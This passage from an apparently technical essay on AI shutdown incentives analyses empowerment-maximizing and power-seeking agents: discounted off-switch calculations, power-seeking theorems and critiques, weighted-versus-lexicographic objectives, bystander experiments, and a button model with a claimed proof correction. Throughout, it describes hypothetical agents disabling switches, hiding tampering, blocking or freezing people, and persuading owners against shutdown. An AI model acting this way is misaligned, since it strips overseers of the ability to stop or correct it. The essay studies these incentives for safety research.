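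These numbers rest on the assumption that the person is part of the channel and has fixed habits. This assumption also removed the robot's reason to wait in the original game. It is a simplification, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents. A real overseer who noticed scratches around the switch would probably become more likely to press it, and an agent that modelled this would have a reason to be careful, or to hide the scratches.

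### The long run

For an agent that plans ahead, even a small chance of a press adds up. Suppose it collects 4 bits at every step while it is on, the chance of a press between one step and the next is 0.01, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. With the switch disabled, the agent expects

$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.99} = 400$$

discounted bits. With the switch live, each later step counts only if nobody has pressed the switch by then, so the total is

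$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 201$$

The agent thus loses half of its future to a 1% chance of a press. A greedy agent with a one-step horizon would lose only 1% of its score, or 0.04 bits, to the same switch.

In general, if *q* is the chance of a press at each step, a live switch costs the planner a fraction γ*q*/(1 − γ + γ*q*) of its total. Almost the same fraction appears in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies an agent with an ordinary reward. A "child" earns a reward *r_o* from its own activity, and a "mother" interrupts it with requests. The child can spend one step on switching her off, after which nothing interrupts its reward. With *p* as the chance of an interruption, the child keeps her only if the reward for caring for her is at least *R\**, where

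$$\frac{R^*}{r_o} = \frac{\gamma^3 p}{1 - \gamma + \gamma p}$$

This ratio is about 0.82 in the world where the researchers trained the child. When they set the child's own reward high enough, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs of each STOP condition, but the probability of this was close to zero in the correction conditions. The paper concludes that the reward for care would have to grow with the child's own reward. Similarly, if an empowerment maximizer receives a fixed bonus for leaving its switch alone, the bonus stops being enough once the agent finds a place with more options to protect.

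### When the agent leaves the switch alone

Disabling the switch may remove more of the agent's options than it saves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such drawbacks for future work, but they are easy to add to the 16-outcome model. Suppose the switch shares its wiring with the robot's arm, so that cutting the wire also removes some of the robot's outcomes. If the person presses the switch at random 10% of the time, the robot has 3.6 bits of empowerment while the switch works. It therefore cuts the wire if doing so leaves 13 outcomes (3.70 bits), but not if it leaves only 12 (3.58 bits).

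This protection is much weaker against a planner. In the long-run example, the planner has 201 discounted bits of empowerment if the switch stays live. With no switch and only five outcomes, it would have 2.32 bits per step, or 232 in total. The planner would therefore permanently give up 11 of its 16 outcomes to remove a 1% risk. It would also accept up to 34 steps with no empowerment while it worked on the switch, even if the person could still press it during that time.

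An agent may also have no means of disabling the switch. Clark distinguishes an *incentive*, which exists where the agent has some worthwhile way of making an override less likely, from a *regret*, which remains where it has none. An agent with a regret behaves well but still fails Soares and colleagues' test of incentives. It is also hard to be sure that an agent has no way of making an override less likely. A locked steel box around the switch doesn't stop a robot from staying out of the room, as the safety-stop robot's map would lead it to do. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) goes much further, suggesting that an advanced AI could reduce its exposure to shutdown by gradually moving industry off Earth, away from infrastructure that people control.

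The most deceptive case is an agent that can already block any press of the off switch. Empowerment measures the outcomes an agent could bring about, even if it never does. Suppose the robot can always see someone coming and cover the switch in time, without giving up any of its other actions. All 16 outcomes are still available, so it has 4 bits of empowerment with the switch intact and gains nothing by disabling it. If it can also choose to let the person press the switch, being switched off becomes a 17th outcome, so its empowerment is higher if the switch keeps working.

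When somebody reaches for the switch, the robot must block the press or its empowerment drops to zero. It could leave the switch untouched for years and then block the first real press. Inspecting the switch would not reveal the problem, nor would a long record of good behaviour during which nobody tried to press it.

### The power-seeking theorems

The argument so far concerns one unusual objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask whether agents with other goals would also keep their options open. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state. They define a state's power as the average success that an agent starting there could achieve over many possible reward functions:

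$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and *V\*_R* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for *R* collects. The definition subtracts the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

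The theorems' claims about "most" reward functions are based on taking any reward function, shuffling its values among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. Suppose each of the 16 outcomes is a state where the agent can remain forever, and "off" is a 17th. If all 17 rewards are different, "off" gets the highest one in 1 of every 17 shuffles. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward therefore prefers to stay on in 94% of cases.

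Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could remain forever. A terminal off state is such a state, and an agent that enters it cannot leave, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour avoiding an immediate death, although few resemble the game's actual score. A separate theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires a symmetry that is hard to satisfy, in which one choice offers everything the other offers, up to a relabelling of states.

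The researchers conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". They also conjecture, but have not proved, that agents that discount the future very little will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

An empowerment maximizer prefers by design not to be switched off. If empowerment is written as a reward function, the off state gets zero, the lowest reward any state can have. The theorems show, by a counting argument, that many other agents would share this preference.

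Power is also more tightly linked to behaviour when it is the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more POWER than another (0.75 against 0.67), yet is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, an optimal agent gives up the extra power to get more reward. An agent that maximizes power itself would take the action that leads to more of it.

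POWER depends on how well an agent could achieve its possible goals, but empowerment counts outcomes whether or not they would serve any goal. In the choice of interfaces that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse, a board with seven toggles gives a person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps but achieves none of the four goals they might have, while the interface that achieves any of the four gives only 3.70 bits. An empowerment maximizer at the toggle board would protect its 9 bits against a shutdown, whereas an agent with one of the four goals would have nothing there to protect. An empowerment maximizer may therefore resist shutdown even where most goal-directed agents would have no reason to.

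(The two measures can also disagree about control over time. Turner and colleagues describe two environments in which empowerment is equal at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. They suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories instead, which is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do.)

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

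*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes what follows from these theorems. They are meant to support the worry that AI systems will seek power until they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that this requires showing much more than that power is useful. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about things such as fairness and other people's welfare.

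Against Turner and colleagues in particular, Thorstad raises three objections. They bear differently on an agent for which empowerment is the goal itself.

The designer of an empowerment maximizer chooses its objective, so one can calculate what that objective favours. This avoids a serious objection to predictions about agents with unknown goals, which is that shuffled reward functions are weak evidence about any particular agent. An agent that values helping an old lady across the street, and strongly disvalues robbing her, acts on those values and not on a shuffled version of them. Training gave it these values for a reason, so it need not be lucky to have them. The point about competing values also does not apply to a pure empowerment maximizer, although it does apply if the designer gives the agent other goals as well.

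A second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. There it might, for example, count sheep in many different ways. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' method of counting implies that most agents will go there. Thorstad argues that either designers can remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realize that these states are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

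An empowerment maximizer would go to Dreamland if it could tell the states there apart, even though they are all equally pointless, because pointlessness does not affect its score. A Dreamland with 32 distinguishable outcomes gives it 5 bits, compared with 4 in the 16-outcome world. It would still get 4.5 bits if a person there pressed an off switch at random 10% of the time, so it would accept a working off switch in exchange for more options. A designer could use this preference to keep the agent away from other things. However, the agent would still be running in Dreamland, where it would gain half a bit by disabling the switch, and it would be of no use to anyone outside.

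Thorstad's remaining objection is that the claim that an agent will avoid shutdown is separate from the claim that it will disempower people. This objection still applies when empowerment is the goal. In the 16-outcome model, an agent that has disabled its switch has 4 bits of empowerment, and controlling the person as well would add nothing. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. This matters directly to an empowerment maximizer, because a mechanic who can repair its wheel is more useful to it free and able to work than locked up.

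How far the agent would go depends on what people could still do to it. If the person can repair the switch, the agent gains by keeping the tools away from them. If they can build a new switch, call for help or cut the power to the building, the agent gains by preventing those things too, as long as each step removes fewer of its options than it protects. Avoiding shutdown can therefore lead to disempowering people, but none of the theorems establishes that it leads to the disempowerment of humanity. Clark, who thinks the incentive against human override holds for almost any settled goal, concedes a similar point about Gallow's criticism: "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

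Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument that AI agents will seek power and identifies another limit on it. Without information about an agent's final goals, its options often can't be ranked by power, so the theory can't predict which one it will choose. An empowerment maximizer doesn't have this gap, because every state has a score once the designer has fixed the agent's actions, sensors and horizon. Tarsney finds the theory more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent could prevent all the repairs and new switches without giving up many other options, whereas a floor robot that has only cut a wire would still depend on people for its next battery.

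## Ranking human empowerment above the robot's own

An agent that maximizes only its own empowerment gains nothing by letting someone else control its off switch. One remedy is to make human empowerment a goal too, and to rank it above the agent's own. Salge and Polani discussed this in 2017 as part of a plan to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics with quantities that a real robot could calculate.

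### Three measures in place of three laws

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Salge and Polani doubt that anyone can build a robot to follow laws worded this way, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. In their scheme, human empowerment replaces the First Law, human-to-robot transfer empowerment replaces the Second, and the robot's own empowerment replaces the Third.

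They illustrate the first of these with a simulated laser beam that blocks a person's way. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. A robot that maximizes human empowerment therefore steps into the beam without any rule about lasers, though only when the person is close enough to get through. When the robot is far from the person, its position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, because nothing it does there changes what the person can reach within the horizon.

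Salge and Polani offer the three measures as background goals for a robot that has some other job, and they don't claim the measures are a complete ethics. The measures can conflict, so a designer has to decide how to combine them.

### Strict ranking and weighted sums

Asimov's laws form a strict ranking. A robot built this way picks the actions that give the person the most empowerment. If several tie, it picks the ones among them with the most transfer empowerment, and it considers its own empowerment only if there is still a tie. The alternative is a weighted sum, in which the robot maximizes

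$$w_H E_H + w_T E_{H \to R} + w_R E_R$$

and a large enough gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another.

Strict ranking is technically feasible. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the Three Laws as its example of a task that is hard to express as a single reward. It presents algorithms that find the policies that maximize a first reward, then choose among those by a second reward, and so on. It also proves that the algorithms converge.

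Salge and Polani object that the lower goals would never matter, because two actions will nearly always differ slightly in human empowerment, and under strict ranking any difference decides the choice. A robot would throw itself down the stairs if that gave its owner an extra thousandth of a bit of empowerment. The objection applies to realistic settings, where estimates of empowerment are rarely exactly equal. In simple simulations ties are common, as the flat part of the laser map shows.

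Their main example of a worthwhile trade-off comes from the game companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues tested a situation where an enemy threatened the companion and another threatened the player at the same time. When the player could survive a hit, the companion first escaped its own attacker and let the player take the damage, then killed the player's enemy, and finally dealt with its own. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

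Both choices follow from the weights of 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own and 0.3 for the companion's influence on the player. Suppose each quantity is 2 bits. The companion's death lowers the weighted sum by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, because a dead companion also has no influence. An injury that reduces the player's empowerment by half a bit lowers the sum by only 0.25. The player's death lowers it by 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, because the companion cannot influence what a dead player senses.

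An injury reduces empowerment only because the researchers changed the model so that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. A character with half its health points acts successfully half the time. Without this change, the companion would ignore an injury until the player could die within the two actions it looks ahead.

Salge and Polani point out that the companion violated the strict order of the Three Laws when it saved itself first, and that the player may well have preferred it that way. A lost health point is a small price for keeping an ally. (The evidence is a single scene with enemies whose moves the companion could predict exactly.)

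Salge and Polani make the same point with a thought experiment. A robot can either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed, though all of them are peaceful. The First Law, read strictly, requires it not to scratch the person. They think some harms must be small enough to accept instead. A weighted sum would allow such a trade-off, but they see no obvious way to choose weights that aren't arbitrary.

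### What the off switch is worth to a person

The same trade-offs apply to the off switch. If a person can choose among ten outcomes and switching the robot off is an eleventh, the switch adds log₂ 11 − log₂ 10 = 0.14 bits to the person's empowerment. In the 16-outcome example, disabling a switch that somebody presses at random 10% of the time raises the robot's empowerment by 0.4 bits.

With equal weights on human and robot empowerment, the robot disables the switch, for a net gain of 0.26. With a weight of 1 on human empowerment, the robot leaves the switch alone only if the weight on its own empowerment is below about 0.34. Under strict ranking, it also leaves the switch alone, because no gain in its own empowerment can offset the person's loss.

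The game companion's weights would fail this test. The companion's own empowerment is weighted at 0.4 times the player's, so disabling the switch would gain 0.08 and lose 0.07. The transfer term would strengthen the incentive to disable the switch, because a companion that might be off has less influence on the player.

No single weight is safe for every person either, because the switch adds less to the empowerment of someone who can already do more. For someone with 1,000 possible outcomes, one more adds 0.0014 bits, so the weight on the robot's own empowerment would have to be below 0.004. Planning ahead also lowers the safe weight. The planner that faced a 1% risk of a press at each step gained 199 discounted bits by disabling its switch. At 0.14 bits per step and the same discount factor, the person with eleven outcomes loses at most 13.8 discounted bits, so the weight would have to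 be below 0.07.

The switch's effect on human empowerment also depends on how the designer counts outcomes. If the person can switch the robot off *and* still do any of the ten other things within the horizon, the switch doubles the outcomes from 10 to 20 and adds one bit. With equal weights, the greedy robot then leaves the switch alone. If the model's human sensors register only the person's own position, as in Salge and Polani's simulations, switching off a robot across the room changes nothing that the person senses, so the switch adds zero bits.

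In that last case, the options tie on the top goal of a strict ranking, so the robot's choice depends on the lower goals. If transfer empowerment ranked second, the robot would protect the switch, because its sensors do register the effect of a press. It would disable the switch if its own empowerment ranked second.

Even when the person can sense the press, strict ranking protects only the person's total number of bits, not the switch itself. Suppose the robot could use the wiring of its off switch to power a door that leads to two more rooms. The person would lose one outcome and gain two, going from eleven outcomes (3.46 bits) to twelve (3.58 bits), so a strictly ranked robot would take the switch apart. The person might well object, but in bits, being able to stop a robot counts for no more than being able to enter another room. A designer who wants it to count for more has to rank the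 switch as a separate goal.

Attempts to fix the problem of ties can also make the off switch easier to give up. One approach is to allow some slack, so that nearly equal options count as tied. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who wants to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time. With slack, the robot would no longer throw itself down the stairs to raise the person's empowerment by a thousandth of a bit. But the off switch accounts for only 4% of the person's 3.46 bits in the robot example, so with 5% slack, a working switch and a broken one would count as equally good for the person.

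*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a cap instead. It replaces the value *Q* of an action with min(τ, *Q*), so that all actions above the threshold τ tie. With a cap of 3 bits, ten outcomes and eleven are both good enough, and again a lower goal decides what happens to the switch. (Thresholds are also hard to learn with. The 2024 paper reports that the usual value-learning methods perform very poorly with them in most cases.)

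### When a useful robot should stay on

Salge and Polani suspect that a designer may not need to combine the measures. They conjecture that a robot that maximizes only human empowerment, with a long enough horizon and a good enough model, would also look after itself and respond to people, because a working and responsive robot gives people more options. If every robot on Earth were gone, for example, people would have fewer machines to carry out their instructions and protect them, and would spend years rebuilding. Over a long enough horizon, the loss would reduce human empowerment far more than a scratch would.

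Guckelsberger and colleagues had made a similar claim about their companion, and so suggested strictly ranking the player's empowerment first as an alternative to their hand-picked weights. Neither team tested the claim. It is plausible, but it counts against strict ranking as a remedy, because the ranking was supposed to remove the robot's incentive to stay on.

Suppose a person can reach 40 outcomes with the robot's help and 10 without it. Switching the robot off lowers the person's empowerment by 2 bits. When the person reaches for the switch, a robot that maximizes human empowerment does better by blocking the person's hand, even if it gives its own empowerment no weight.

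The robot might still keep the switch working. Salge and Polani explain that the usual calculation fixes a sequence of actions in advance and leaves out how another agent would react during it. The person's empowerment score can therefore count pressing the switch as an available option, although the robot would prevent it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which uses a different measure of human power, also lists as a possible result an AI system that sometimes refuses to be destroyed or even paused.

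Such a robot has one advantage over a robot that maximizes its own empowerment. An action can lower a person's empowerment as well as raise it, so the robot can be unsure whether carrying on would help or harm that person. The same kind of uncertainty gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait. If people pressed the switch only when the robot was about to reduce their options, the robot should let them.

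But people also press switches because they want a quiet evening, or because the robot is annoying, and are happy to lose a few options. The more often they do this, the less the robot can learn about their empowerment from a press. A robot that is confident in its own estimate of their empowerment will then overrule them.

A long horizon would also give the robot reasons to restrict people in other ways. Salge and Polani compare this to environmental law, which limits what people may do now to prevent damage later. They consider human empowerment best suited to short-term matters, such as not blocking someone's path, and note that longer horizons would need better methods. With a short horizon, the robot would not block the hand for the person's long-term good, but the calculation would also leave out the robot's usefulness over the years. It would then no longer produce the self-preservation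 that the conjecture was meant to explain.

### Whose empowerment comes first

A ranking that puts "human empowerment" first doesn't specify which human to empower. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user. The researchers generated 400 worlds of 5 × 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. In each, the user and the bystander walk toward goals that reappear elsewhere when reached, and the assistant learns by trial and error how to help the user. The user starts next to boxes that can trap them, so that the assistant has something to help with.

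The assistant's objective was either to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They repeated this for four sets of abilities, with 100 worlds each.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
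|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. By the paper's definition, any fall counts, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score around 50%. The figures near 50% therefore show that harm to bystanders is common, but a much higher figure, such as the 96%, suggests that helping a user usually causes it.

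Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes toward the bystander's goal and then staying on it for the rest of the episode. Others left a bystander boxed into a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze people did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as interference. They suggest that an empowerment-maximizing assistant has less reason to freeze anyone because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the 2013 collision simulations, in which the maximizer avoided a randomly moving agent.

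The important case for shutdown is a bystander who holds the switch, such as a colleague of the user, a safety officer or a stranger near an emergency stop. If a strict ranking puts only the user's empowerment above the robot's own, breaking the bystander's switch may not affect the user's empowerment, and the robot can then choose based on its own. Breaking the switch may also increase the user's empowerment, because the user keeps a working assistant. A robot that could freeze people could stop anyone walking toward the button. The experiments included no off switch, so they don't show that a trained assistant would do this.

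The obvious correction is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tested this in 110 further layouts, where an agent must pick up a key before its goal counts. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the random worlds. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander collected more reward and the user significantly less.

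Adding up several people's empowerment again requires choosing weights, this time for each person. The researchers used equal weights and see no correct answer about whom to favour. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes the empowerment literature, including Salge and Polani's proposal, for not saying how to combine several people's empowerment. It proposes a fair way to aggregate power across people and over time, but switching off a useful machine can still lower even a fair total.

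### Human empowerment as the main goal

Jacob Cannell makes the most ambitious case for human empowerment in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. People want different things, but nearly all long-term goals are easier to achieve with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AI system that increases people's long-term empowerment would therefore help them whatever their values are, and nobody would have to describe those values in detail. On this view, selfish and altruistic systems differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximize.

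Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques as early evidence. An assistant in a grid world learned to open a door for another agent without knowing what that agent wanted. It also learned to move out of the way so that the other agent could collect a reward at the end of a tunnel, but only when its planning horizon was long enough. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent has few options inside.

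An off switch has little place in this plan. Cannell argues that corrigibility is useful only if a system starts out with the wrong objective, and is not needed if human empowerment is a good enough objective. The plan therefore depends on the objective being right, and much of the discussion below the essay is about ways it might be wrong.

Several commenters point out that people use up power on purpose, for example by paying for expensive meals, taking submarine trips, or tying themselves to trees in protest. One commenter cites an experiment in which an assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave human empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, since a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground. Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test, and that landing safely would be the empowering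 choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life after the mission. Cannell concedes that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title includes "almost", and suggests learning the short-term part from people directly.

Turning off a helpful machine also uses up a person's power, because they give up what it could have done for them, just as the pilot who lands gives up the options they had in the air. Cannell's answer about fuel doesn't apply here, because the machine may stay useful for as long as it runs. One commenter raises the hardest case, asking how the system would react if a person decided to end their life after living for centuries. Cannell expects that a system devoted purely to that person's empowerment would not want them to give up, though it might no longer be able to stop them. The commenter replies that if people have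 to overpower the system or negotiate with it to get something they may legitimately want, "we're back to corrigibility".

Another commenter worries that such a system would change people instead of serving them. A machine could spend Monday earning money for its owner or brainwashing the owner into a more effective seeker of power. Both plans raise the owner's empowerment from Tuesday onward, and the commenter doesn't see how the formula would distinguish the good one from the bad one. Cannell replies that a system cleverer than its owner would do better to earn the money itself. This only claims that earning the money works better, which could be false in particular cases. Being better at earning money also would not stop the machine from talking its owner out of a shutdown, which takes much less effort than earning a fortune.

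The essay also gives reason to doubt that a designer can leave out the agent's own empowerment, even by ranking it last or giving it no weight. Cannell expects an altruistic system to seek power for itself at first, because a more capable system can do more for people later. Cannell adds in the comments that the system would probably need a drive for its own empowerment to become capable at all. During that period, it has the same reasons as a selfish system to protect itself from the off switch. Cannell accepts that the two kinds of system would be very hard to tell apart by what they say or do, and proposes testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings instead. The designers would have to do this early in training, when they are also most likely to find a fault and want to switch the system off.

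## A robot that maximizes human power, with a pause button and a destroy button

A designer could leave out the robot's own empowerment and make its only goal to increase what people can do. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham develop such an objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and work out how the robot would treat two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually keeps the pause button and disables the destroy button. Their evidence is a worked model with one person and six states. Because of an algebra error in the proof, their numbers greatly understate how fragile the robot's tolerance for being paused is.

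### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals the person could reach, not by channel capacity. A goal is any set of states of the world that the person might want to bring about. For each goal *g*, the robot estimates the person's capability, *C*, which is the chance that they would reach the goal if they had it, with a discount for each step of delay:

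$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and the person's discount factor γ_h lies between 0 and 1. (If the world model ends before the person reaches the goal, *C* is zero.) The expectation depends on a model of how a person with that goal would behave, including their mistakes, and on what the robot would do. The robot never tries to guess which goal the person really has. It adds up all the possible goals and converts the sum to bits:

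$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can reach any of 1,024 goals with certainty has 10 bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (the researchers favour 2), so goals that the person can reach reliably count for more than goals they are unlikely to reach.

This makes the measure differ from channel capacity even in simple cases. Suppose a person can choose which of two coins to toss. One coin decides between outcomes 1 and 2, and the other between outcomes 3 and 4. The channel capacity is one bit, because the outcome shows which coin the person chose. But the person can reach any given outcome with a probability of at most ½. With ζ = 2 and only these outcomes as goals, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so the measure is zero bits.

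The new measure also takes human error into account. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the wrong one about 5% of the time, and makes more mistakes with longer lists. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula implies that the robot would offer this person about 18 options, because with a longer list, the added mistakes would lower the measure more than the extra options would raise it. A robot that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could. In a one-step choice, the new measure is at least as high as the channel capacity if the person never makes mistakes, every outcome is a goal, and ζ = 1.

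Counting goals does not automatically exclude useless ones. Every state of the world must satisfy at least one goal on the list, and if a designer lists every position of a board of pointless toggles as a goal, the robot will value the board. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure if some goals have many more variations than others.

### From one person's power to a long-term total

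The robot next combines the power of everyone it affects:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where *I_h* is the power of person *h*, and ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with the least. Take ξ = 1 and two people with one bit each, so that the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and *P* is zero. If the robot takes away one person's only bit, that person's term rises to 1, and the total falls below zero however much power the other person gains.

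A last formula covers time and uncertainty:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

The robot's discount factor γ sets how much weight later steps get. A higher η makes the robot prefer power that stays even over time, and a higher ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham derive these forms from lists of conditions that the total should satisfy, much as economists derive measures of welfare.

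The button example assumes one person and ρ = 1, so *P* simplifies to ξ*I*. Each step then adds a loss of 2^(−*aI*), where *a* = ξη, and the robot tries to keep the discounted sum of these losses low. With *a* = 1, each bit of power the person loses doubles the loss for that step.

### Six states and two buttons

The person has *y* bits of power while the robot is running and helping, and only *x* bits without it. The robot can enable or disable each button, but only while it is running. An enabled pause button adds one bit, because the person can reach each of their other goals with the robot either running or paused, which doubles the number of goals. An enabled destroy button adds another bit for the same reason.

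| Robot | Buttons enabled | Person's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Neither | *y* |
| Running | Pause | *y* + 1 |
| Running | Pause and destroy | *y* + 2 |
| Paused | Pause | *x* + 1 |
| Paused | Pause and destroy | *x* + 2 |
| Destroyed | – | *x* |

The robot expects the person to pause it with probability *p* and to destroy it with probability *q* at each step where they can. In the equations, *p* equals the share of time the robot spends paused, as long as nobody destroys it. The robot compares three plans: disabling both buttons, enabling only the pause button, and enabling both.

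If *x* and *y* are large and *d* = *y* − *x* is the value of the robot's help in bits, the proof gives an approximate condition for the pause button. The robot prefers enabling it to disabling both buttons when

$$\gamma p d < 1$$

The button gives the person one extra bit all the time, and the pauses take away *d* bits for a fraction *p* of the time. The robot accepts the button if the average loss, *pd*, is less than one bit.

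A destroy button has to meet a stricter condition, because the person never gets the robot's help back. The robot adds it to the pause button only if

$$\gamma q\,\big(1 + d(1 - \gamma p)\big) < 1 - \gamma$$

With γ = 0.99, *d* = 10 and rare pauses, *q* must be below about 0.0009. Heitzig and Potham also solved the model numerically for *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and γ = 0.99. The robot disabled the destroy button unless *q* was negligible, and it enabled the pause button if *p* was below about 1/11.

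Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will disable the destroy button in most cases, and will enable the pause button unless *p*, *q* or *y* − *x* is too large. This bears out Salge and Polani's conjecture that self-preservation returns when a robot maximizes only human empowerment, at least for this measure and this small model. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this clearly a fault, since the robot avoids being stopped only when doing so increases human power as they measure it.

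### The slip in the proof

The proof assigns a loss of *I*^(−*a*) to a state in which the person has *I* bits, but the paper's own equations for *P* and *L* give 2^(−*aI*). With *a* = 1, a fall from 100 bits to 90 raises the first loss by 11% but multiplies the second by 1,024.

With the loss that follows from the equations, enabling the pause button is better than disabling both buttons if

$$(1-\gamma p)\,2^{-a(y+1)} + \gamma p\, 2^{-a(x+1)} < 2^{-ay}$$

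The left side weights the loss while the robot runs and the loss while it is paused. Multiplying both sides by 2^(*a*(*y*+1)) and rearranging gives

$$\gamma p\,\big(2^{ad} - 1\big) < 2^{a} - 1$$

The absolute values of *x* and *y* have dropped out. With *a* = 1, *d* = 10 and γ = 0.99, the robot enables the pause button only if *p* is below about 0.001. It would accept being paused for one step in a thousand, where the published figure is one in eleven. The limits are close together for a slightly useful robot and move far apart as the robot becomes more useful:

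| Bits lost while the robot is paused (*d*) | Goals with the robot, for each goal without it | Highest *p* under the published approximation | Highest *p* under the corrected condition (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The same correction lowers the limit for the destroy button from about 0.0009 to about 0.0000025 per step, again with *d* = 10 and rare pauses.

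The mistake probably comes from the paper's predecessor, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In its button example, power is measured in numbers of goals instead of bits, and each enabled button adds one goal. A loss of the form *y*^(−*a*) is correct there. The limit of 1/11 would be right for a robot that raises the number of goals a person can reach from 90 to 100, a gain of 0.15 bits. In the later proof, the same numbers are treated as bits, so the robot multiplies the number of goals the person can reach by 1,024.

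One example in the earlier version conflicts with the equations in the later proof. In the example, the person has 100 goals with the robot, and *p* and *q* are both 0.01. The earlier version reports that the robot disables both buttons only if the person would have about one goal left without it. The equations give a limit of about 49 goals, even with power counted in goals, so the robot would disable both buttons if its absence merely halved what the person could do.

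A designer can restore the lenient limit by choosing a very small *a*. With *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 10, the corrected condition allows *p* up to 0.07, and as *a* approaches zero it becomes the published condition. But *a* is the product of ξ and η, and ξ must be at least 1 to protect a person's last bit from being traded for gains to someone else who has one bit. The designer would therefore have to shrink η, which would make the robot more willing to take power from people at one time in exchange for more at another. The settings in the 2025 simulation, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, give a limit of about 0.0006 for a robot worth 10 bits.

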